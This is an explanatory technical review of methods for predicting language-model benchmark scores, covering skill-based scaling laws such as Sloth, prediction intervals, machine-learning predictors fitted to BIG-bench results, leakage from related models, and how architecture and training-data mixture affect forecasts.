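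The fourth column of the table shows Sloth without family intercepts. Like the family-blind compute curve, this version can be applied to a family with no tested models, and it was more accurate than that curve for these five families. It was also slightly more accurate than full Sloth on Gemma and Falcon. However, it fails on unusual families. Its error was 14.4 points for CodeLlama and 14.9 for DeepSeek-Coder, both of which were trained with a focus on code, while most of the six benchmarks test general knowledge and common sense. Family intercepts reduced those errors to 5.3 and 9.5 points. Maia Polo and colleagues conclude that a shared intercept is good enough for some benchmarks but not for all.

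A second test gives the predictor the two smallest models of each family, just enough to fit a separate compute-curve slope for each family. The results support the concern that these slopes would be noisy. Qwen2's two smallest models have 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and its largest has 72 billion. The compute curve with Qwen2's own slope missed by 18.5 points on average, while Sloth with three skills missed by 4.8. For Yi-1.5, the compute curve's error rose from 2.3 points with one known model to 6.5 with two. These two errors are not quite comparable, because the second test no longer includes the 9-billion-parameter model as a target, leaving only the longest extrapolation. But the predictor with separate N and D had an error of 1.8 points in both tests, so the harder target is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

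Maia Polo and colleagues also adapted Ruan and colleagues' principal components to models that had not yet been trained. They predicted each component from compute and converted the results back into benchmark scores. With one known model per family, the predictions were off by 3.9 points for Yi-1.5 and 10.5 for Gemma. With two known models and a family-specific slope, the error on Qwen2 was about 45 points, making the forecast useless. In other cases, the method often underestimated large models, such as Yi-1.5 on MMLU and GSM8K. One probable reason is that each predicted score is a straight line in log compute, so it cannot steepen as an S-curve would when a family reaches the middle of the score range.

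These numbers are somewhat biased in Sloth's favor, because Maia Polo and colleagues chose three skills after seeing which number of skills predicted best. They also compared Sloth with the observational method on the task Ruan and colleagues had in mind, where the target model's benchmark scores are known. The two methods had similar errors when predicting the coding performance of the two 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, and the instruction-tuned model's performance on a test of emotional intelligence.

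Sloth can also predict the skills of an untrained model, which the observational method cannot do by itself. A second curve, fitted to the models that have results on a new task, then converts those skills into a score on that task. Maia Polo and colleagues left both 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models out of the fitting data and predicted their coding scores with what they call decent accuracy. For AgentBench, too few models had results, so they had to remove the family intercepts to avoid overfitting. They also extend the method to repeated sampling, where a model gets several attempts at each question.

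### Does a skill depend on size or on training text?

Since Sloth uses the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D) separately, its slopes should show what each skill depends on. Maia Polo and colleagues call the first skill reasoning. It has high loadings on GSM8K, the advanced mathematics problems, GPQA, BBH and both versions of MMLU, and it follows N closely and D only weakly. The second, which they call knowledge, has high loadings on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande and rises with both N and D. The third, instruction following, loads mostly on IFEval, and instruction tuning raises it far more than any change in size or training text within the range of the data.

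The fitted slopes also imply a best way to divide a training budget between parameters and tokens. For about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, Sloth's optimum is 31 billion parameters and 0.18 trillion tokens for reasoning, but 0.37 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for knowledge. Both optima sit at limits that Maia Polo and colleagues placed on the number of tokens to keep the formula within the range of the data, and they would be even more extreme without those limits.

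There is good reason to distrust these recommendations. Cai and colleagues, a group that includes several of the people behind Sloth, fitted a closely related predictor to an enlarged version of the same data and got nearly the opposite result for two of the skills. Their slopes, with standard errors in brackets, are:

| Skill, named after its main benchmark | log N | log D | log N × log D |
|---|---|---|---|
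| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.43 (0.05) | 0.77 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.02) |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.32 (0.09) | 0.15 (0.03) |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 0.84 (0.06) | 0.38 (0.08) | −0.04 (0.02) |
| Logic and language (BBH) | 0.66 (0.11) | 0.45 (0.15) | 0.01 (0.05) |

In this fit, mathematics scores depend more on the amount of training text, and common sense scores depend more on model size. With 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, the recommended model for HellaSwag has 18 billion parameters and 0.15 trillion training tokens, while the one for mathematics has 0.18 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The two papers agree only that BBH scores depend more on model size. The product term introduced in Sloth is clearly important in this fit only for instruction following.

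The disagreement may come from how developers train families. The Yi-1.5 base models were all trained on the same number of tokens (D), and the Llama 3 models also shared a single value of D. When D is constant within a family, the term in log D adds the same amount to every member's skill, just as the family intercept does. Data from such a family therefore can't separate the effect of more text from the effect of a better recipe. Sloth leaves every intercept free, so its estimate of the effect of D comes mainly from families whose members differ in D. Cai and colleagues assume that a family's efficiency is unrelated to how much text its models were trained on, which lets them also use comparisons between families. But newer families tend to have both more text and better recipes, so the slope for D could include some of the benefit of the recipe.

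This doesn't affect a forecast if the planned model will have the same number of training tokens as the small model from its family, because the intercept then cancels any error in the slope for D. It can affect the forecast if the developer plans to train the larger model on much more text. In the table of five families, one small model helped the compute curve most for Yi-1.5 and Llama 3, and in both of those families the small and large models had the same number of training tokens.

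### A range instead of a single number

Sloth estimates a single score without indicating how far off it might be. Cai and colleagues keep Sloth's three-stage structure but change two assumptions so that the predictor can also give a range.

Sloth treats each family intercept as a separate unknown. Cai and colleagues' first change is to treat a family's intercepts as a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution shared by all families, with an average of zero. They estimate how strongly the intercepts for different skills are correlated across families. For example, a family that is unusually good at BBH tends to be good at mathematics and common sense too, with correlations above 0.5. A family's results on one skill therefore give some information about its other skills.

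The second change adds random scatter around the curve. Scores follow a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. Where the curve gives an average score of μ, the variance is μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), and each benchmark has its own φ. Scores on a benchmark with a low φ scatter widely around the curve.

Treating the family as a random draw pulls the estimate for a new family toward the average of all families. In the invented example, the small model's score implied an intercept of 0.51. Suppose that intercepts vary between families with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that a single model's result scatters around its family's curve with a standard deviation of 0.25 on the same scale. Part of the 0.51 is then probably luck. The best estimate of the intercept is 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.25²) = 0.8 of the observed value, or 0.41, and the estimate at 10²⁴ FLOP falls from 0.88 to 0.87. With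 more results from the family, the estimate would depend more on those results and less on the average of all families.

This approach suits the data, which contain 285 models in 170 families. Because many of the families have only one or two members, few intercepts could be estimated well in isolation. Cai and colleagues chose four skills using a standard criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. They tied each skill to one benchmark that measures only that skill, so that each skill has a fixed meaning.

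The procedure predicts a range for an untested model's score by running many simulations. Each one draws a plausible set of slopes, loadings and other coefficients, to allow for error in fitting them. It then draws plausible intercepts for the family, given the results of its tested members, and finally draws a score from the beta distribution. The middle 95% of the simulated scores is the *prediction interval*. If the assumptions hold, the true score should fall inside it 95% of the time.

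Cai and colleagues predicted the scores of the largest models in several families, including Qwen2 72B, Yi-1.5 34B, Llama 3 70B, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using fitting data that included smaller models from the same families. They removed every model of the same size derived from the one being tested, since a fine-tuned copy of Llama 3 70B, for example, would have revealed the original's score. Nearly all the 95% intervals contained the actual score. The intervals were narrow for most benchmarks but wide for GPQA and for MuSR, a test of solving problems embedded in long stories. Scores on those two benchmarks do not rise consistently with parameter count.

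That is encouraging but not a strict test of the 95% figure. Eleven models and 12 benchmarks give at most 132 intervals, of which six or seven should miss. Misses are also likely to cluster, because an error in one family's intercepts affects several benchmarks at once. Intervals that were too wide would easily pass such a test. The intervals also don't account for a family that scales unusually well or badly, because all families share the same slopes. Cai and colleagues suggest family-specific slopes as a next step.

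Most of the width of the prediction intervals comes from the scatter of scores around the curve, not from uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. Adding more families would therefore do little to narrow the intervals unless the predictor also gained new information about each model.

The same framework can make a prediction for a family with no tested models. Without results to update the intercepts, it draws them from the distribution for all families. On the invented benchmark, with the same standard deviations as before, the estimate at 10²⁴ FLOP returns to 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 0.93. One result from a small model in the same family raises the lower end to 0.79 and leaves the upper end at 0.93. Cai and colleagues tested only families with smaller members in the fitting data, so nobody has yet checked whether the wider interval for a new family is reliable.

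## How well does a predictor trained on past results handle new tasks and sizes?

The single curve and *Sloth* both assume that scores follow roughly an S-shape as size or compute grows. General-purpose machine-learning methods don't need that assumption, because they can fit whatever patterns exist in a large table of past results. The table can describe both the model and the test. Ye and colleagues tried this in 2023 with the published results of BIG-bench. The language models in their study are old now, but the study is still useful because it evaluates the same predictors on increasingly difficult prediction problems.

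### The BIG-bench records

BIG-bench is a collection of tasks from many researchers, on subjects such as linguistics, mathematics, physics, common sense and social bias. Many tasks have subtasks, such as two-digit subtraction within arithmetic. Ye and colleagues kept 56,143 results from 51 models in 6 families on 313 subtasks. They dropped subtasks with fewer than 100 questions, where luck has a large effect, and subtasks on which every model scored zero.

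Each record gives the model's family and parameter count, the subtask, the number of worked examples in the prompt (0, 1, 2, 3 or 5) and a score between 0 and 1. The six families are GPT-3, Gopher, PaLM and three versions of Google's BIG-G. One BIG-G version is a mixture-of-experts series, and the other two are the same dense series with its answers sampled at different levels of randomness.

The predictor's input has a yes/no column for each model family, each individual model and each subtask. Six columns give the parameter count: the total, the count without token embeddings, a compute-matched count, and the logarithm of each. One column gives the number of worked examples, and a few more identify the scoring rule. The input leaves out training tokens and training compute, and the study uses family and size as proxies for them.

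A subtask's column contains no information about the subtask's content, so it helps only if the fitting data include other results on the same subtask. The columns for models and families have the same limitation.

### From the table to a score

This invented table has two families, Alpha and Beta, with two models each.

| Model | Sums, 1 example | Sums, 2 examples | Sums, 3 examples | Trivia, 2 examples |
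|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha 8B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Alpha 70B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Beta 8B | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Beta 70B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The simplest predictor in the study starts from the average of all scores, then adds one number for how strong the model is and another for how easy the task is. It reached an R² of 0.71 on a random tenth of the BIG-bench records that had been hidden from it. It assumes the gap between two models is the same on every task. In the invented table, however, Alpha 70B leads Alpha 8B by 0.42 on sums with two examples but by only 0.20 on trivia.

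Matrix factorisation allows for such differences. It assigns every model a short list of numbers and every task a list of the same length, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds the sum of the products to the simple prediction. If one entry comes to represent arithmetic, a high value for Alpha 70B raises its predicted arithmetic scores without changing its predicted trivia scores. The lists correspond to *Sloth*'s skills and loadings, but they are derived from scores alone. Matrix factorisation raised R² to 0.81.

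Nearest-neighbour methods estimate a model's missing score on a task by averaging the results of the models whose known scores are most similar, with more weight on the closest matches. They can use similar tasks instead of similar models. Both versions reached about 0.90.

All of these methods treat "Beta 8B" and "Beta 70B" as labels and don't use the difference in size. Tree ensembles and neural networks use the size columns directly. A decision tree sorts records into groups by a series of questions, such as whether the model has more than 50 billion parameters, and predicts each group's average score. A random forest, which averages many such trees, reached an R² of 0.94. Gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another and fits each to the remaining errors, reached 0.95. A small neural network also reached 0.95, with an RMSE of 0.05. It passes the columns through a few layers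 of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function between layers.

### Hiding more of the table

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because averaging nearby scores can give a close estimate without any information about size or family. Suppose the hidden entry is Beta 70B's score on sums with two examples. Its scores with one and three examples are 0.35 and 0.42, and their average, 0.385, is only 0.015 below the hidden score.

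If all three of Beta 70B's scores on sums are hidden, the obvious estimate adds Alpha's gain from 8B to 70B, 0.42, to Beta 8B's 0.12. This gives 0.54, which is off by 0.14. If Beta 8B's scores on sums are also missing, the only evidence of how the families compare is that Beta trails Alpha by 0.05 on trivia. Subtracting that from Alpha 70B's 0.64 gives 0.59, which is off by 0.19. If the whole Beta family is hidden, the only estimate left is Alpha 70B's 0.64, which is off by 0.24.

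Ye and colleagues ran real versions of most of these tests:

| What the test hides | Neural network, R² | Neural network, RMSE | Boosted trees, R² | Model-plus-task average, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random records | 0.95 | 0.050 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Every size in a family, for one subtask and number of examples | 0.94 | 0.056 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Every number of examples, for one model and subtask | 0.93 | 0.062 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
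| All of a family's results on a subtask | 0.89 | 0.074 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Whole families on a third of the subtasks | 0.86 | 0.084 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Accuracy falls at almost every step, and the boosted trees lose about twice as much accuracy as the neural network. The network's advantage over the simple average also shrinks, from a 59% lower RMSE on random records to a 39% lower RMSE in the last test.

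In the last test, the researchers divided the families into three groups and the subtasks into three groups, then hid the scores for one pairing of groups at a time. The hidden families' scores on the other two-thirds of the subtasks stayed in the fitting data. This setup was meant to imitate a developer who runs a new family on some tasks and wants to predict the rest. The R² of 0.86 therefore applies to models that already have many scores, and the researchers never tested a family with no scores. If the family groups were equal in size, each test hid two families, so at least one of the three BIG-G series was always available.

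R² also overstates how well a predictor compares models on one task, because much of the variation in the table comes from some tasks being easier than others. Within a task, the neural network's average Kendall rank correlation was 0.61 on random records and 0.42 in the last test. Ignoring ties, 0.42 means that it ordered 71% of pairs correctly. Boosted trees ranked better on random records, with 0.67, and Ye and colleagues recommend tree methods for ranking and the neural network for exact scores. In the last test, however, the differences between these methods were smaller than the variation between sets of hidden families and tasks.

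A developer in this position must also choose which tasks to run. The study compared subsets of tasks by how well their results predicted a new family's remaining scores. The best of 5,000 random eight-task subsets did as well as BIG-bench Hard, a popular set of difficult tasks with 24 subtasks in this data. Even 16 tasks chosen at random matched it. Variety seems to matter most, since running one task from each group of similar tasks worked about as well as searching for the best subset. BIG-bench Hard's creators chose its tasks for difficulty, not to be representative.

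### Which scores were hardest to predict?

Scores were harder to predict for larger models than for smaller ones. This held even when the researchers fitted a separate predictor to 1,000 records from each size group, so a shortage of data on large models didn't cause it.

Scores without worked examples were also harder to predict, but for a different reason. Results with worked examples didn't help much in predicting them, because scores often jump when the first example is added and then rise more steadily. When the predictor learned only from records of the same kind, scores without worked examples were not clearly harder to predict than the rest. Predictions for Gopher, which had few records, improved a lot when the predictor also learned from other families. Their R² was 0.74 with only Gopher's results and 0.87 with every family's.

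The neural network often predicted scores that were too high on the combinations of model family and task it handled worst, including sudden improvements in large models that never happened. Ye and colleagues call overestimation a common mistake. However, they found these cases by looking for low R², which favours tasks where scores stay flat, because any overestimate there lowers R² sharply. The examples therefore don't show how large the bias is overall.

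On emergent tasks, where scores stay near chance for small models and rise steeply for larger ones, the neural network's R² was 0.94, compared with 0.95 on the other tasks. This seems to contradict the results above. One of the five most predictable tasks was modified arithmetic, a standard example of a sudden jump in scores.

The random split explains most of this. If a model's score jumped with one worked example and with three, it is easy to predict the jump with two. Another family's results on the same task can also show roughly where the jump occurs. The researchers suggest this explanation and expect that predicting a jump from a description of the task alone would still be difficult.

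Two other features of the test help the predictor. Scores on a task with a jump vary widely, which raises R² for the same size of error. The data also exclude every subtask on which all models scored zero, where a future jump would be hardest to foresee because no earlier model had shown any sign of one.

### Predicting the largest models

A developer planning a bigger model needs to extrapolate from smaller ones, which random splits barely test. In separate tests, Ye and colleagues hid all the results of the largest GPT-3 model and all those of the largest PaLM model. For comparison, they hid all results with three worked examples and predicted them from those with zero, one and two. They then repeated each test with a tenth of the hidden results available, either to choose the predictor's settings or as extra training data.

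| Hidden results | None available | A tenth used to choose settings | A tenth added to fitting data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three worked examples | 0.93 (0.062) | 0.94 (0.059) | 0.95 (0.055) |
| Largest GPT-3 | 0.70 (0.131) | 0.82 (0.102) | 0.88 (0.083) |
| Largest PaLM | 0.15 (0.271) | 0.57 (0.192) | 0.68 (0.167) |

*Each cell gives R², with RMSE in brackets.*

Predictions extend easily from two worked examples to three, but not to a larger model. With an R² of 0.15, the predictions for PaLM are close to useless. Guessing PaLM's average score for every task would have given an RMSE of about 0.29, compared with the predictor's 0.27.

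The largest GPT-3 model was an easier case than the largest PaLM model. When it was hidden, the fitting data still included several smaller GPT-3 models and larger models from other families, such as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Hiding the 540-billion-parameter PaLM left only two smaller PaLM models, and no other model in the data was close to its size.

The design of the predictors probably made their predictions worse. A tree ensemble gives the same prediction for every size beyond the last threshold in its trees, so it cannot continue an upward trend. A neural network can, but it isn't constrained to follow a sensible curve. The yes/no column for the hidden model is also a problem, because it is 0 in every fitting record and 1 when the prediction is made, so the network has no data from which to learn the column's effect.

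The researchers blame overfitting, and the middle column of the table supports this explanation. Those tests used the leaked results only to choose settings and decide when to stop training, not to fit the predictor, yet R² for PaLM rose from 0.15 to 0.57. Settings that work well for predicting more results from small models can evidently work poorly for predicting a large one. A developer could choose better settings without any leak by holding out the largest existing models from the fitting data and tuning the settings on those.

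Adding a tenth of the results to the fitting data helped further, but part of that gain again comes from near-duplicates. If each subtask has five records for the new model and a random tenth of all records is added, about a third of the remaining records share a subtask with at least one added record. A developer can legitimately get such results by running part of the evaluation, but only once the model exists.

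### Matching the test to the use

A random split measures how well a predictor fills gaps in a nearly full table of scores, so it suits someone who has such a table. A developer planning a larger member of an existing family should instead hold out the largest models, and someone with a new benchmark should hold out whole tasks. Estimating how well the predictor would do on a new developer's first model requires holding out whole families. Testing forecasts about future models requires holding out everything released after a certain date, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does.

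Public leaderboards make it easy to misjudge how well a predictor generalises, because many of their entries are modified copies of other entries. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,934 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, about 60% of which were fine-tuned from another model or made by merging several. The study compared ways of predicting the scores of 200 test models. Predictions from a neural network that used architecture, parameter count and whether the model was fine-tuned or merged had a correlation of 0.26 with the actual scores. Averaging the results of each model's direct relatives gave 0.52, and a form of matrix factorisation that gives related models similar representations gave 0.58.

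It is reasonable to predict the score of a new Llama 3 fine-tune from a relative's score, but this is impossible for a model with no relatives in the data. If a random split puts close relatives in both the training and test sets, a predictor can do well by matching them, and its measured accuracy won't carry over to a new family. A fair test also keeps fine-tuned copies and merges of the test models out of the training set.

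*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a predictor that learns from past training runs to forecast the rest of a new run from its beginning. Developers often train a batch of nearly identical models, varying a setting such as the learning rate. When the fitting data included other runs from the same batch, the predictor's error was 79% lower than that of assuming the curve would stay at its last observed value, but only 28% lower when the whole batch was left out. These figures are for training curves and don't carry over to benchmark scores, but the same kind of leak occurs in benchmark prediction when the fitting data includes close relatives of the model being tested.

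### Families and tasks with no scores at all

*Sloth*'s main tests always gave the predictor results from at least one small model in the family. In *ModelLens*, Cai, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested a predictor without any results from the family. It ranks models for a given dataset using 1.62 million published results from about 47,000 models, including vision and speech models. Its inputs include size, family, name and a text description. In one experiment, they removed all results from 13 language-model families, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek, and then ranked the 4,943 hidden models.

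For model families missing from its training data, the predictor's overall ranking was no better than chance. Its weighted Kendall rank correlation was −0.08, compared with 0.16 when the data included those families. Cai, Mo and colleagues emphasize the top of the ranking, where a measure of how well the predictor chose its top ten models fell only from 0.76 to 0.72 (1 is perfect). They conclude that the predictor still finds strong candidates in unfamiliar families.

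I doubt the second measure supports such a strong conclusion. In the paper's gap-filling test, ranking models by parameter count alone also scored 0.72 on this measure, even though its rank correlation was about zero. The two tests use different data, but this result shows that a poor ranking can score 0.72.

The experiment may also be too harsh, because the predictor kept an input for each hidden family but had no results from which to learn what it meant, so the input in effect added noise. A neutral "unknown family" value might have worked better. Hiding a family hardly changed the top-ten measure for Yi and Granite but lowered it by 0.13 to 0.17 for Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and DeepSeek. The paper's explanation is that those four families differ more from older models in architecture or training data.

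A milder test held out 375 models released after those in the fitting data, some of which could have had older relatives in that data. The rank correlation was 0.40, compared with 0.06 for ranking by size alone and 0.87 for filling gaps in the score data. None of these experiments measures the error in predicted scores, so they can't show how many points off a forecast for an unfamiliar family would be.

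Other recent studies also test the predictor on families left out of the fitting data, but give it some results from the model being predicted. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts benchmark accuracy for new families, including one with an unusual architecture and a size outside the fitting range, after observing part of the training run. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) runs each model on a tenth of a benchmark's questions, and its best method predicts the full scores of left-out families with an average error of about 1.5 points. A small sample of a model's own answers seems to remove most of the difficulty of predicting scores for an unfamiliar family.

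New tasks need a different approach, because a yes/no column for an unseen task is empty. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) instead gave language models a written description of the task and how it is scored, without the dataset's name or any results, and asked them to estimate the score that GPT-4 or GPT-4o would get. On 1,523 results from 2025 papers, GPT-5's estimates had an MAE of 14.8 points, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the average. Its error was nearly the same on newly introduced datasets (15.1) as on established ones (14.7), so it was probably not just recalling published scores.

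In a small trial on some of the same descriptions, seven doctoral students had a mean absolute error of 19.6 points, only about 2 points better than guessing the average. An error of 15 points is too large to decide whether a model will reach a required score, but it may be good enough to spot a planned benchmark that would be far too easy. The study has only two target models, both from the same developer, so it tests new tasks but not new sizes or families.

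## Do architecture and training data improve the prediction?

When nobody has tested any model in a family, the family name doesn't help, but a description of how the developer built the model might. For example, a predictor that has learned how programming scores vary with the share of code in the training text could apply that relationship to a new developer's first model.

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, tested how much descriptions of architecture and training data improve predictions based on size and number of training tokens. They collected facts about 92 base models released from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. All are dense transformers, the standard design, which uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens. The researchers excluded fine-tuned models, merges and mixture-of-experts models.

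### Describing a model without naming its family

The researchers had about 50 features to choose from. Some describe the architecture, such as the network's width, its number of attention heads, how it represents token positions and how it normalises (rescales) the numbers passing between layers. Others describe the training text: the number of tokens, the share in English, and the shares from the web, code, books, reference works and academic writing.

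Many developers don't publish their data mixture, so the researchers also estimated it from text the models wrote. They gave each model only a start-of-text marker and collected 5,000 to 10,000 samples. GPT-4o-mini sorted the samples by type, and other software measured properties such as sentence length and the frequency of question words.

A check of this method compared its estimates with the known makeup of some models' training text. The correlation was 0.92 for the share of web text and 0.68 for code, but only 0.37 for books. These models were trained on three public datasets, so the check covers few distinct mixtures.

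Liu and colleagues fitted boosted trees for each benchmark, starting with N and D as the only inputs. They then repeatedly added whichever feature reduced the error most, stopping when no feature reduced it by at least 0.01 points. They measured the error by three-fold cross-validation, which divides the models into three groups and predicts each group's scores from the other two.

| Benchmark | Median score | Log-linear fit on N and D | Trees on N and D | Trees with added features |
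|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 12.3 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HellaSwag | 12.3 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| HumanEval | 11.8 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| LAMBADA | 16.9 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

*Mean absolute error in points. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage.*

The added features reduced the error on every benchmark in the study, by 3% to 28% relative to using N and D alone. On MMLU, though, most of the improvement came from replacing the log-linear fit with trees, which cut the error by 4.4 points without any new inputs. The added features cut it by another 0.4 points. Unlike a straight line, trees can fit both the flat stretch of MMLU scores near chance and the rise after it.

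For HumanEval and LAMBADA, trees on N and D were barely better than the log-linear fit, but the added features reduced the error by another 1.2 and 2.7 points, respectively. The selection procedure chose the share of code in the training data as a feature for both benchmarks. This makes sense because a model trained mostly on code can be good at programming and poor at ordinary English for its size.

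### Relatives in the fitting data

The 92 models include 17 from the Pythia family and 11 from CodeGen. Pythia has eight pairs of same-size models, with one model in each pair trained on the original dataset and the other on a copy without duplicate documents. Liu and colleagues don't mention keeping families together when they divided the models into groups. If they divided them randomly, the fitting data used to predict a Pythia model's score included about 11 of the other 16 Pythia models on average, and included the other model in its pair about two-thirds of the time.

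The errors in the table therefore measure how well the predictor estimates scores for models from mostly familiar families. They don't show how well it would predict the score of a new developer's first model, where descriptions of architecture and training data could help most.

The features may also seem more useful than they are because the fitting data includes other models from the same family. For MMLU, the selected features include the length of text the model handles in training and whether its layers contain bias terms (constants added to their outputs). Neither seems likely to have much effect on a model's knowledge of law or medicine, but together they help identify the family, and the trees can then predict a score close to those of its other members. Some of the gain may therefore come from the features acting as a family intercept. The study doesn't test a predictor with N,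 D and a family label, so it can't show whether the design choices add useful information beyond the label.

Feature selection is another reason for caution. With about 50 candidate features and only 92 models, some features will reduce the error by luck. The researchers chose features by their effect on the error and then reported the error on the same models. They repeated the comparison with 50 random seeds and got extremely small p-values, but because every seed used the same models, this shows only that the gain is stable within this collection, not that it would appear in another one.

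Like the boosted trees fitted to BIG-bench, this predictor cannot extrapolate to larger models. Even within its range, only six models have more than 50 billion parameters, and all six are Llama or Qwen models.

### What the features show

Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to examine what the trees had learned. A feature's Shapley value is the amount, positive or negative, that it contributes to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. N and D had large effects on every benchmark. Among the other features, the share of code in the training data stood out. More code was associated with higher scores on HumanEval but lower scores on LAMBADA, HellaSwag, Winogrande and ARC. The researchers estimated that 15–25% code was the best compromise and that about 8% was best for language tasks alone.

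Models whose generated text contained more question words tended to do better on ARC and Winogrande, perhaps because they had trained on question-and-answer text. Models that generated more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

Architecture had smaller effects, apart from features closely tied to size, such as network width. The method of encoding token positions and the type of normalisation mattered on some benchmarks. Publication bias could explain part of these effects, since developers are more likely to release a model with an unusual design if it does well. To check this, Liu and colleagues compared models with and without each design choice on about six benchmarks, adjusting for N and D, and then corrected for the tendency of noisy comparisons to give the largest effects. Rotary position encoding was associated with a gain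 of 1.5 points, and RMSNorm, a simplified normalisation, with a gain of 2.3 points. The correction can't account for unreleased models.

The results of that check are associations, not causal effects, as its largest clearly positive estimate illustrates. Models with grouped-query attention scored 3.4 points higher than the others, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 6.3. In this design, several attention heads share part of their computation, which is meant to save memory when the model is running, not to raise scores. But the design became common in recent models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which also had better training text. Adjusting for N and D doesn't remove differences in text quality, so the estimate also includes the effect of better text.

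The same problem affects any feature that developers tend to change along with others. A predictor can use such a feature as long as developers keep changing them together. It would mispredict the score if a developer added grouped-query attention to an old recipe, or used a new recipe without it.

To test the effect of the data mixture, Liu and colleagues trained several models with 460 million parameters that differed only in their training text. They stopped each after 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the planned run, and compared losses because accuracy is too noisy in such small models. Raising the share of code from 10% to 20% lowered the HumanEval loss from 1.53 to 1.35. Raising it to 25% lowered the loss to 1.33, but 30% code did not lower it further. The LAMBADA loss was lowest with 10% code, at 3.41, and reached 3.43 with 25%.

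These runs support a trade-off, at least in small models early in training, although performance on language tasks fell only slightly. Every mixture had at least 10% code, so the runs couldn't test the estimate of 8%. The evidence on web text is weaker. TruthfulQA accuracy fell from 28.9% to 28.0% as the web share rose from 30% to 90%, but the benchmark has only 817 questions, and chance alone moves a score like this by about 1.6 points.

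### Changing one choice at a time

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used controlled experiments to compare the effects of data and architecture. They retrained models with one choice changed and also included published models, for a total of more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

For each checkpoint, they measured the loss on general text and the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. As training continues, both losses fall, and the checkpoints trace a curve:

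L_test ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

L_text is the loss on text, L_test is the loss on the benchmark, and E_text and E_test are the lowest values these losses could reach with that training data. K and κ set the shape of the curve. If checkpoints from a different architecture fall on the same curve, the architecture doesn't affect how a given loss on text translates into a loss on the benchmark.

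Changing the training data moved the curve a lot. Changing the architecture or the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, moved it only slightly. Model size, the length of text used in training and the optimiser settings had almost no effect. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, carries forward a fixed-size summary of earlier text instead of looking back at every token. The following results are for models with about 420 million parameters after training on about 8 billion tokens.

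| Training text | Architecture | General text | MMLU | HellaSwag | Five-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.51 | 3.23 | 4.70 |

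*All figures are losses, so lower is better. The Pile is a version without copyrighted text.*

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average loss on general text, but their average benchmark losses differ by 0.74. Switching from Llama to Mamba changes the average benchmark loss by at most 0.16. The best dataset depends on the benchmark. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu do far better on MMLU, while models trained on C4 do slightly better on HellaSwag.

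This comparison shows that broad data categories can hide differences that matter for prediction. FineWeb-Edu and C4 both consist of web pages, but FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that a filter classified as educational. A predictor using those categories would give the same MMLU score to a model trained on FineWeb-Edu and one trained on C4 if they had the same N, D and web share. Text that the models generate may help distinguish them. Liu and colleagues rated the educational quality of such text, and their selection procedure chose a version of that rating as a feature for predicting both MMLU with worked examples and GSM8K.

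The controlled results are about losses rather than benchmark scores. Some of the models never scored above chance on ARC's harder questions, even though their loss on the answers fell smoothly. The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves were also small.

### Architecture still matters

These experiments don't rule out that architecture affects scores through loss. A better architecture may reach a lower loss with the same N and D, which would give it a higher score on the same loss-to-score curve. A predictor based on N and D would miss this gain.

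*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) measured such a gain in larger models. It includes 16 training runs of Llama-style models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens from the same dataset. Half of the models had Canon layers, which Allen-Zhu invented and which mix each token's internal numbers with those of the three tokens before it. These layers and a related change to position encoding raised the average score over 13 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.5 points and the MMLU score by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

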